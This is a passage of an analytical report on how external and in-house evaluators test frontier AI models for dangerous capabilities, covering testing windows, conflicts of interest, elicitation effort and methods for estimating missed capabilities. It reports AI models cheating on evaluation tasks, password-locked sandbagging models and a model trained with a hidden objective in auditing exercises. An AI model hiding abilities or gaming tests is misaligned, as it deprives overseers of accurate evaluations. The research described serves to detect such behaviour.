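The constant 10% daily chance of discovery is the weakest assumption. Teams usually try their best ideas first, and some capabilities are much easier to reveal than others. If half of all capabilities have a 20% daily chance of discovery and the other half have only 2%, the team still misses 73% of them after three productive days, as before. But after 15 days it misses 39% instead of 21%, because nearly all the remaining capabilities are the hard kind. In this case, if the 20-day test finds nothing, there is still a 14% chance that the model is dangerous. A team can't tell from the first few days of a test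 whether the chance of discovery is constant or split this way.

The daily chance can also rise. A team may need ten days to build a specialised tool and find nothing until it works, so a week-long test would miss everything the tool reveals. Teams may also have to return to setup. METR's bug notice arrived on the ninth day, and a team that has to repeat its work loses days that the formula counts as productive. Evaluators could test these assumptions by publishing the day they first saw each capability, but none of the reports described here does so systematically.

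### The argument for longer windows

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the length of access affects the kind of work a team can do. They write that with one to three weeks, evaluators mostly use basic prompting, public benchmarks and existing red-teaming methods, which find obvious vulnerabilities and give a rough idea of what a model can do. Evaluators usually lack time to invent or adapt tests, build a scaffold for the model, or rerun tests that failed. With longer access they can do all of this, and can repeat tests often enough for the scores to be statistically reliable.

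Longer testing can also lower a score. Charnock and colleagues expect fewer false alarms when evaluators have time to rerun tests and learn more about the model. For example, Glazunov and Brand's scores fell after they removed the unintended easy crash.

The argument rests on reasoning about how evaluators work and on what they have reported. Nobody in this literature has given one team a week and an equally good team a month with the same model. Charnock and colleagues assume a fixed number of staff, so more days mean more expert hours. This is a fair simplification, but it leaves open whether ten people could do in one week what two people do in five. Ten people could run and read more tests in that week, but they would still have trouble fitting in several rounds of changes to a scaffold when each attempt takes two days.

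A developer who can't offer more time can partly make up for it with better access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. An evaluator who can see them doesn't have to ask the same question hundreds of times to estimate how often the model gets it right. But Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access, and that extra documents help little if a team has no time to read them. Better access therefore helps most when a team already has a good test and wants a precise score, and much less when it still has to think of the test.

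Charnock and colleagues name three drawbacks of longer windows. A release may slip. The company's staff have to supervise the outside evaluators for longer, when they may already be short of time to set up safeguards against leaks. And the model may change so much over 20 business days that the version the evaluators test is too different from the one the company releases.

A company can avoid delay by starting the tests earlier, but then the evaluators work on a less finished model. METR's first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was out of date after three days. Repeating a small part of the tests on the final version would take less work than repeating everything, and AISI made some check of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6 when it confirmed that its early findings seemed to hold. To reduce staff costs, Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and using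 common standards to shorten negotiations over terms. They think companies can probably manage these burdens, noting that companies often choose to undergo outside assessments that no law requires.

### The cost of new tasks

A team gains little from twenty days of testing if its tasks are too easy for the model. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Five months later, METR had no usable data on several of the longest tasks because GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated.

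The team also has to find out how long each task takes a person, usually by paying people to do it. For a set of tasks that imitate the work of AI researchers, METR collected attempts that took human experts about 44 working days, according to the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*. Each task had a twist to stop models from reciting a standard solution. For example, one asked for a language model built without division or exponentiation. One attempt at a 40-hour task takes a person a full working week, and a careful team would want several attempts.

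Chris Canal of EquiStamp expected to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for each unpublished software flaw used in cybersecurity tests, so ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone had written a test. A week after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported that one leading AI company had dismissed his concern, telling him that its model could find new flaws by itself using the open internet. That would save the money, but it would mean letting a capable model search for weaknesses in software that other people are using.

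Tasks also become less useful over time. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, developers may be training on it. Evaluators then have to write new tasks and keep them private.

Little of this work fits inside a testing window, even one of 20 days. A team has to do it in the months between releases, when it may have no new model to try the tasks on and no developer is waiting for a result. An evaluator with a long window but no funding for those months will probably use the window to run old tests more carefully.

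### Testing during training and before internal use

In January 2025 METR argued that a powerful AI model can cause harm while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended. Testing just before release makes sense for products such as cars and children's toys, which can harm people only after they buy them. METR recommended that AI companies forecast a model's abilities before training it and test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

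Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, went further after the Hugging Face break-in, writing on X that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expects a clever model with bad goals to cause harm during training or internal tests. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing helps but doesn't solve the problem of containing something much smarter than its makers.

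Testing a model partway through training can warn a company of a dangerous capability, but it is poor evidence that the finished model will lack one. If a half-trained model can already write a working exploit, the company knows it needs tighter security and can act at once. If the model can't, that result may be out of date within weeks, because further training is meant to make it more capable. METR still considers testing before release necessary and objects only to relying on it alone.

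Early access can also save time later. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available sooner and resemble the one the developer will release. It could then spend the last days before release checking that the results carry over. AISI called it an open question how similar the two models must be. In the illustration, the team could do the setup and some of the search before the final window, though a method that failed on the proxy might work on the released model.

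METR now prefers to assess companies periodically as well as testing single models at launch. After its Frontier Risk Report of early 2026, it carried out another such assessment from August to October. In its progress report, METR said that, for misaligned behaviour, these periodic assessments are much more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its release. The release still matters for misuse by the public, because that is when the public first gets to try the model.

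### Testing after release

After a model's release, outsiders have raised estimates of what it can do, as Glazunov and Brand did for GPT-4 Turbo and XBOW did for GPT-5. The American government institute also attacked ChatGPT Agent after its launch, but it found a weakness in the product's defences rather than a new ability of the model.

None of these is a clear case of a developer claiming that a model lacked a dangerous capability and later being proved wrong. Such cases may be rare, or they may be hard to see because a criminal who discovers that a model can do something dangerous has good reason to keep it secret.

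AISI has suggested testing a model again after a significant change to the product, such as a longer context, a link to new software, or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. It also suggests retesting after a discovery elsewhere, such as a new agent framework or a new way round safeguards. These discoveries are harder to plan for, because the developer may have changed nothing. An evaluator who kept the old tasks and scaffold could repeat the test with little extra work, but only if the developer still offers the same version with its safeguards reduced.

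The value of a late discovery depends on how the developer distributes the model. If people use it through the developer's own servers, the developer can add safeguards or, as METR notes, withdraw the model to stop the misuse. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, people can keep using their copies. This was true of the DeepSeek and Alibaba models that METR tested in 2025.

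## Do evaluators gain or lose by finding a dangerous capability?

Even when testers have enough skill and time, what they stand to gain or lose may affect whether they try one more test. A dangerous capability is bad news for the company that built the model, and most outside evaluators depend on that company for pay, access or both. Some evaluators also benefit from an alarming result. Evaluators have described several of these pressures in writing, but nobody seems to have measured how much they change the results of AI tests. The best measurements of similar pressures come from pollution audits and drug trials.

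### The company's own team

If an in-house team finds that a model crosses one of the company's danger thresholds, the company may have to build expensive safeguards, limit who can use the model or delay the launch. A score just below the threshold triggers none of these measures. The testers may own shares in the company, and their colleagues may have worked on the model for a year.

A company's decision about a model's risk can depend on one test. In its review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, METR (2025) noted that an older model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which OpenAI used to measure whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. METR therefore thought ProtocolQA scores were especially important to whether OpenAI would class a model as "High" risk.

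At METR's request, OpenAI checked ProtocolQA for faults and fine-tuned gpt-oss on material more like the test to raise its score. An earlier version of the test had made models look better than they were, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model.

Without falsifying anything, a team hoping to find no dangerous capability might readily check surprisingly high scores for bugs but never get round to fine-tuning the model. Checking those scores is good practice, but a team that checks only its high scores will correct only the errors that make a model look dangerous. There is no sign that OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, since it accepted METR's advice both when it could raise the scores and when it could lower them.

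Outsiders could rule this out more easily if companies publicly committed to their thresholds before testing. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the "High" class. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them.

Companies also have a reason to want high scores, because a model that is good at hacking is useful to security firms and impressive to others. Anthropic entered Claude in human hacking competitions throughout 2025 and published the results. Claude often placed in the top 25% but lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges. Anthropic presented this as a warning to defenders, but it is also good publicity. A company may want an ability to look strong at launch but fall below the threshold in the safety report. It can get both without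 lying if different teams measure the ability with different tasks and scaffolds. This is an inference from the incentives, and no company has said it does this.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) suggests that the company doesn't only want low scores. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure". It advises outside evaluators on how to get the most from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding software. If a score is still rising as the budget grows, OpenAI wants the evaluator to report it as a lower bound. It cites AISI tests in which ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in good elicitation, since a weak setup makes its models look less capable than they are.

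A company that misses a capability risks embarrassment. Petrov and Volkov still use Meta's CyberSecEval 2 scores as an example of an evaluation that underestimated AI, though it isn't clear that this has hurt Meta. A delayed launch is certain to hurt a company right away, while a missed capability hurts it later, and only if somebody finds the capability and traces it back to the failed test.

### Non-profits that need access

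METR takes no payment from AI companies, so it has no contract to lose, but it could lose access to their models. Lawrence Chan told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' good side, and he blamed this dependence for expensive benchmarks and short testing windows. If he is right, evaluators can't easily demand more days without risking the relationship. Chan did not give an example of a company cutting off an evaluator over a finding.

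METR has described how this dependence affects its work. When it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, it let each company withdraw without public notice until that company had approved the use of its private information. METR wrote that it offered this exit, and challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong objection, partly because it needed strong working relationships. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

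METR stands by its conclusions. These concessions affected what the public learned afterwards, not how hard METR tested the models. Readers can rely on the problems METR reported, but its silence about a company doesn't mean it had nothing to report.

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an undated post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She noted that AI companies let METR use their models for free and that METR has to compete with them for researchers. She also wrote that METR would accept donations from some of the companies' employees, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR has since tightened that rule and says it can't accept donations from any employees of the leading AI companies. It still uses large amounts of free tokens.

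So far, METR has not lost access over its criticism. In May 2026 it published its view that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, has three later entries on work with Anthropic: an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. In October Anthropic also took METR on as an embedded evaluator.

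This is only one case, and METR may be the hardest evaluator to punish. Journalists would notice if Anthropic stopped working with it, but a company could quietly stop inviting a small, little-known group. METR had also only criticised Anthropic's reasoning in a report, not shown that a model due to launch the following week could help build a weapon.

Safety groups may gain from alarming results, which can bring press coverage and donations. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, though nothing shows how much of that money its more worrying findings attracted. METR's *Why donate?* cites the group's Frontier Risk Report, but it also cites a finding more likely to calm people than alarm them, that experienced programmers in an experiment overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

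A group that gains from alarm might exaggerate a danger, and a company that wants to launch a model might miss one. If a group claims that a model can write a working exploit, a sceptic can ask to see it run. How much the exploit would help a real attacker is much harder to check, so a group with a stake in the result has the most room to exaggerate there.

### Evaluators who charge

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should be paid for their work, as in older industries. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fee at market value, and it refuses work if the fee depends on the outcome. It takes no other grants or investment from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation. These rules became more important in January 2026, when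 Apollo left its fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles another group's money, and became a public benefit corporation, a company that has a declared social purpose but can take money from investors.

Even when an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on what it finds, its chance of being hired again might. Suppose a small firm earns most of its income from one AI company. In the last week of a contract, one of its engineers sees signs that the model can do something that would delay the launch. The firm wants the contract for the next model, so it may decide that the signs are too weak to mention.

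Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list other ties of this kind. An assessor may own shares in a former employer that can't be sold yet, or hope for a job at a company under assessment. They compare the risk to Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

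No AI evaluator has publicly said that it lost a contract because of what it found. Such a case would be hard for outsiders to detect, since the parties may have agreed to keep even the contract's terms secret. Finding nothing could also hurt an evaluator, because a security firm known for missing things won't attract many customers. It is plausible that evaluators lose business both for finding dangerous capabilities and for missing them, but neither effect has been measured in AI testing.

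### Government institutes

AISI and its American counterpart are public bodies and don't need the companies' money, but they can test unreleased models only if the companies agree. Anthropic, for whatever reason, did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI. An institute may also hesitate to embarrass companies that its own government hopes will invest in the country. But a striking result, such as the one from Zero Energy, helps an institute justify its budget. These last two pressures are inferences from the institutes' position.

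Companies welcome some findings. OpenAI publicised how the American institute had broken into ChatGPT Agent, and described the work as a collaboration to find and fix security flaws. OpenAI could repair the flaws, and it got expert help and good publicity. It can't patch a model's ability to write exploits in the same way, because that ability is part of the general coding skill that customers pay for. An institute that finds a repairable flaw is therefore likely to be invited back, but its good relations with the company are little evidence of how the company would treat a finding that blocked a launch.

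### Who pays, and who approves the report

The published rules on money and publication differ a good deal between evaluators:

| | METR | Apollo Research | OpenAI's terms for outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay from AI companies | None, but free use of their models | A fee at market value | Offered to every tester, as money or help with the cost of using models |
| Does pay depend on the result? | Not applicable | Never | Never |
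| Other income | Donations, including from AISI, and a small contract with the European AI Office | No grants or investment from companies it evaluates | Not covered |
| Publication | Varies from company approval to no approval | Each project starts as secret and has to earn a wider release | OpenAI reviews and approves in writing |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives its terms for testers, with excerpts from its contracts. Under these terms, unreleased models, anything testers produce by using them, and the terms of the contract are confidential. One excerpt requires testers to get written approval before publishing their work. Another lets researchers publish non-commercial results without approval if the results came from a version OpenAI has released to the public.

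Under that second wording, a researcher who saw something alarming in an early checkpoint would need OpenAI's permission to publish it before the launch. The researcher could repeat the test on the public version afterwards, but it may refuse requests that the test version answered, and the finding would come too late to affect the launch.

OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect confidential information and to correct errors of fact. METR made one material change to its post on gpt-oss at OpenAI's request, removing a comparison of OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft that OpenAI considered confidential. METR did not change its conclusions, and it disclosed the edit in a footnote. The deleted passage dealt with the criteria for the "High" class, the subject of the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had only partly followed. Readers still learn that METR was dissatisfied,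 but not how OpenAI's account had changed between drafts.

OpenAI had also limited the questions METR could raise. A recommendation counted only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and METR was not asked whether OpenAI should release the weights. These limits may have been reasonable for a model that was about to launch, but a company has less need to edit an evaluator's findings when it decides what the evaluator is asked.

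METR called the terms for its Frontier Risk Report a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies could withhold private facts but had no right to approve the report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy.

### What happens in other fields

The closest experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some industrial plants had to submit yearly pollution audits from auditors they chose and paid themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second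 year, they paid these auditors partly for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid particles in the smoke), but the technicians found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate reports.

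These results strongly suggest that letting a company choose and pay its own auditor can distort the auditor's report, and that changing the arrangement can fix much of the problem. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI, because many auditors in Gujarat were writing down false numbers and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do that. The worry with AI evaluators is that they stop looking too soon. The researchers also introduced their changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

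Repeating a measurement is also harder in AI. A technician can put a probe in the same chimney and get the right answer within an hour. A second team testing an AI model can prove that the first team missed a capability by finding it, but if the second team finds nothing, both teams may have missed the same capability.

Drug trials offer more data but a weaker design. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to draw conclusions in its favour. By the usual measures of study quality, they were no worse than the others, and they were better at hiding from participants and staff who was getting which treatment.

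Part of the difference could arise because companies choose to pay for trials of products they already expect to work. But a sponsor can also influence a trial through choices that a quality checklist doesn't catch, such as which rival treatment to compare with and at what dose. An AI company makes similar choices when it decides which tasks to use as tests of a dangerous capability and how many tokens each attempt may use, so an evaluation can follow good practice and still lean towards the result its sponsor wanted.

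A drug company wants its trial to detect an effect, which takes effort and money. An AI company that wants a clean safety result benefits if the test detects nothing, which can happen just because the testers made little effort. Sponsorship could therefore distort dangerous-capability tests more than drug trials, though nobody has checked.

### Paying people to find things

All of the arrangements so far at best remove a penalty for finding a dangerous capability. Some proposals would reward it.

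Palisade tried this with two open competitions in March 2025, as Petrov and Volkov describe. It ran the first with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, and 403 teams registered to solve 20 challenges in 48 hours. Palisade chose the challenges expecting its own earlier agent to solve about half of them, but that agent solved 14. Four of the seven AI agents in the contest solved 19, and the best one finished in the top 5% of all registered teams.

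The second competition was harder, with 62 challenges and more than 8,000 human teams. The best AI agent, from a security startup's team called CAI, solved 20 challenges, enough for roughly the top 10%. Palisade's best agent solved five. Palisade's software wasn't built to interact with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. If Palisade had been the only tester, it would have reported that AI agents could solve five challenges instead of 20.

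The two events cost $7,500 in prize money. Petrov and Volkov present this as a cheap way to find overlooked abilities and suggest making "elicitation bounties" a regular practice. But CAI had spent about 500 hours on its agent, so even the whole prize pool would have paid that team only $15 an hour. Palisade invited nine startups that build AI hacking tools, and none accepted, though CAI joined without an invitation. In the second competition, the only AI entrants were CAI and Palisade itself. A regular scheme would need larger prizes or another reason for skilled teams to enter.

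Open competitions also work best with released models and harmless tasks. A company won't give hundreds of strangers an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and nobody should hold an open contest to find the best instructions for making a virus more dangerous.

AI companies already pay bounties, mostly to people who get past a model's defences. OpenAI pays people who show that an attacker can hijack one of its agents at least half the time. It also pays for finding some harmful agent actions. Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many requests, according to Tom Quinn of the news site DIGIT. A bounty for unexpected capabilities would instead pay the first person to make a model do something that its developer had reported it couldn't do.

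Such a bounty would be useful even if nobody won it. Suppose a company says its model can't take over a test network, and offers $100,000 to anyone who shows that it can. If several good teams try for six months and fail, that is much better evidence than a week of failed attempts by the company's own staff. An unclaimed prize means little, though, if nobody made a serious attempt to win it, so the organiser would have to record who entered and how much work they did.

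The main objection is that the reward encourages people to practise the dangerous skill. A winner would also know something that criminals might pay more for. Chris Canal of EquiStamp quoted prices for a single unpublished software flaw that are two to four times Anthropic's top prize for a jailbreak. Finders may also need legal protection. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where the researcher Deb Raji said that AI auditors lack protection against retaliation, and several speakers asked for the kind of legal protection that people who report software flaws already have.

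Koivula and Tlaie would rather change who hires the evaluators. They want AI companies to pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute about 0.05% of what it spends on building general-purpose AI. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million for each leading company in 2025, which they say is similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Evaluators would move to a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

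The proposed fund closely resembles the central pool in Gujarat, but the Gujarat plants had to have an audit, whereas an AI company could refuse to let the fund's chosen evaluator see its model, or stop contributing after an unwelcome report. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies being assessed, should start the fund. A pool would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry.

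A third party could also assign evaluators without handling the money. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) argued in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* that existing arrangements create perverse incentives and allocate effort badly. They proposed an international body of AI developers and outside evaluators to coordinate the testing.

Random assignment works when auditors are roughly interchangeable, and AI evaluators aren't. SecureBio may always be the best choice for a model whose main risk is biological, and randomly assigning a cybersecurity firm instead would make the test worse. Rotation could also replace a team that already knows a company's systems and staff from testing its last three models. The body that picks evaluators would also include developers, who could influence the choice of their own evaluators unless it kept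 them out of those decisions.

Paying a randomly chosen evaluator a fixed fee from a pool still gives that evaluator no reason to keep searching until the end of the testing period. In Gujarat, the auditors knew that a technician might come and repeat their measurements. An AI version could give a second team a random sample of the models that had passed, and pay it a bonus for any capability the first team had missed. The second team would have some reason to exaggerate, so the scheme would suit hacking better than biology. Someone can check an exploit by running it, but experts would have to argue about whether a piece of biological advice helps.

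## How can one tell whether the effort was enough?

Testers can never show that they tried everything, but a developer can show that the testers took steps a careless team would have skipped. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue this for hacking. The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the ability, then divides that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. One of these is that the testers did not under-elicit the model, which would make it look less capable than it is.

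As in AISI's approach, how much effort is enough depends on the attacker. For a sophisticated attacker, testers should add tools and a scaffold, fine-tune the model, and keep revising their setup on practice tasks until they see no more easily fixable failures and further work brings little gain. Ideally, they should continue until no one knows of a method that would predictably bring a large improvement. Someone independent should then read their report and the transcripts of individual runs.

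Goemans and colleagues list the weak points of their argument. Attackers may keep better methods secret, and a government may have a private collection of software flaws to fine-tune a model on. The template also assumes, without evidence, that weak effort by the testers and deliberate underperformance by the model are the only important reasons a test might understate the model's abilities.

### Scores that stop rising

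Evaluators can look for diminishing returns by running the same tests with larger and larger token budgets. A score still rising at the largest budget is only a lower bound on the model's capability, but if the score hardly changes as the budget grows, METR (2026) considers it fine to report the raw score alone, as long as the budget was reasonable.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's use of this method on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. AISI reports that every model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, levelled off within the usual budget. But about 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million.

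Counting only full successes can mislead testers about whether a larger budget would help. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A team that raised the budget from 1 million to 20 million tokens would have seen no completed attacks and might have concluded that raising it further was pointless. McFadyen and colleagues instead counted how many of the attack's 32 steps a model completed, which can show progress long before the first full success.

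AISI also found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a task takes a skilled person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A team can use this to tell before testing starts that a budget is far too small. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest task a model can do has stopped changing as the budget grows.

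Scores may also level off because the test software limits a model's turns or running time, or because the scaffold has a flaw, as in Kim and colleagues' film question. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a token budget that was large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

Besides tokens, testers can put more work into prompts, tools and fine-tuning. METR (2024) published guidelines on when to stop this work. They ask a team to sort the failures it sees on practice tasks into three kinds:

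- Spurious failures have little to do with ability and have a simple fix that works on nearly all tasks. For example, the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea.
- Tradeoffs are failures where a fix for one task may cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but a model that checks nothing will make more mistakes.

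The team must fix or work around every spurious failure. It must also deal with all other major types of failure, or at least fix the five most important causes and find that new ones keep appearing. After the final test, it writes down why each unsuccessful run failed, so that outsiders can check the explanations against the transcripts. AISI did this kind of review on 6,390 transcripts in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faulty tool use. METR also tells reviewers to be suspicious if a team's decisions to exclude or rerun attempts lowered the total score.

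METR's *Autonomy evals guide* estimates that a small, experienced team could do the work it describes in about a month. METR called this advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation this way. The longest METR has reported working on a model before release is three weeks. When it tested o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, it could not confidently set an upper limit on what they could do, because a little work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

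In its 2025 protocol, AISI asks staff to record techniques that failed. These records could also help readers judge a test that found no dangerous capability. A list of fifteen methods that didn't improve the model's performance is better evidence that the model has reached its limit than a final score alone.

Even fine-tuning can stop improving a model's score before the model reaches its limit. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a model may do a task better with strategies no human would use than by copying human examples. If testers fine-tune it only on human solutions, its score may level off at what it can achieve by copying people.

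### Comparing two teams

Suppose Team A and Team B test the same model on the same tasks without talking to each other. Team A gets the model to solve 20 tasks and Team B gets it to solve 15, with 10 tasks on both lists. Together they have found 25 tasks that the model can do.

Team B's list gives a way to estimate how many tasks Team A missed. Team A had found 10 of the 15 tasks on it, or two-thirds. If Team A finds two-thirds of everything the model can do, then its 20 tasks are two-thirds of the total, which must be about 30:

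20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two teams have therefore missed about five tasks. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many of them are in a second catch.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the teams had happened to share 12 tasks instead of 10, the estimate would have been 25, and if they had shared 8, about 38.

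The calculation works only if the teams' successes are independent, so that Team B is no more likely to solve a task because Team A did. In the table below, the model can really do 30 tasks. Team A always solves 20 and Team B always solves 15, but they work in different ways:

| How the teams work | Tasks solved by both | Tasks found in total | Estimated total | Apparently missed | Really missed |
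|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, with different methods | 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| With the same scaffold | 14 | 21 | 21.4 | 0.4 | 9 |
| After dividing the types of task between them | 6 | 29 | 50 | 21 | 1 |

Teams with the same scaffold tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so their lists of successes overlap more and they appear to have found nearly everything. If teams divide the work, their lists overlap less, and they appear to have missed far more than they did.

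Teams' results can also overlap too much when some tasks are much easier than others, even if the teams share no methods. Suppose a model can do 15 easy tasks and 15 hard ones, and each of two teams gets it to do 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, the teams would find about 18 tasks between them. The total estimated from their overlap would also be about 18, although the model can do 30.

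Kim and colleagues' results illustrate this with real data if we treat their two scaffolds as two teams. On the test about criminal charges, the original scaffold solved 53 tasks and the improved one solved 56, with 49 in common. Together they solved 60, and the estimated total is 53 × 56 / 49, or about 61, which suggests that they missed hardly any. But the improved scaffold was a revision of the original, so both could easily miss the same tasks.

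This check also doesn't work when both teams find nothing, because it would mean dividing zero by zero. When two teams each fail to get a model to take over a well-defended network, their agreement is reassuring only if they are good at this kind of work and use different methods. They could test their skill on easier networks, where the model sometimes succeeds, and compare their lists there. In biology, a second team adds less if both teams rely on SecureBio's questions.

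### Testing the testers

A more direct way to check a team's skill is to give it models whose hidden properties the organisers already know. Taylor, Black and colleagues did this at AISI in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Three or four researchers prepared five models. They trained two to do worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the researchers gave odd habits, such as switching languages, to two of them to make them look suspicious.

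A second group of three or four researchers had to work out which of five models were hiding abilities. They had the models' weights and 160 person-hours, about one working week each for four people. They judged only one of the five correctly. They wrote that they were confident only one model should be released, and it was one of the two that were hiding abilities. In a second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could train the models, and they judged two of the five correctly.

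Training worked better at bringing out the models' abilities. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. The researchers also ran out of time to try this on the hacking test, where it would probably have exposed the second model.

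A developer claiming that a model lacks a capability needs to know the model's best score more than whether it was deliberately underperforming. The training results are encouraging in that respect, but the example answers came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. Testers of a new leading model may have no stronger model to use, in which case people would need to write the correct answers.

Anthropic ran another blind exercise in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three found it. The team that failed could only send the model prompts, while the successful teams could also study its weights and training data. The exercise did not include honest models as decoys, so it didn't test whether the teams would raise false alarms. Outside evaluators testing a new model usually have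 access closer to that of the team that failed.

Blind tests like these could give a rough estimate of how often a team misses hidden abilities. If a team found the hidden ability in eight out of ten prepared models, its 20% miss rate could replace the invented numbers in the calculation of what a clean result is worth. METR suggested a similar check, though not as a hard requirement, in which a team runs its whole evaluation on a password-locked model and confirms that the lock doesn't lower the final score.

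There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on such a figure. Taylor and colleagues had only one investigating team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, so they could not estimate a reliable detection rate. Abilities researchers lock on purpose may be easier to recover than abilities a model hides on its own. Other researchers had also designed the models to fool the team, which makes the exercise harder than noticing a badly configured tool. And a team that knows it is being tested may work harder than usual.

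### Leaving a margin for error

Since testers will probably miss something, a developer can set its limit well below the point where a model would be dangerous. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should declare that any safety margin they used is large enough to allow for more elicitation, computing power and time.

It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could solve 60 out of 100 hacking tasks. If a later team could get 1.8 times the first team's score, as Palisade did with GPT-4o, the limit on the first team's score should be about 33. If a later team could get five times the score, as Glazunov and Brand did with GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, the limit should be 12. A limit of 33 would be far too lax in the second case, but a limit of 12 might delay many harmless models.

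A developer could also estimate the margin from computing power. AISI cites research suggesting that good elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests also testing smaller models and using the results to forecast how scores rise with training. A developer could use this method to forecast the score of a model trained with twenty times as much computing power. If that score were still below the danger point, the present model would have a reasonable margin.

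This forecast could fail if scores rise slowly across several small models and then jump. The forecast also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI estimated that progress on hacking tasks was about 60% steeper when it allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. A developer that tests with small budgets would therefore overestimate how far its next model is from the danger point.

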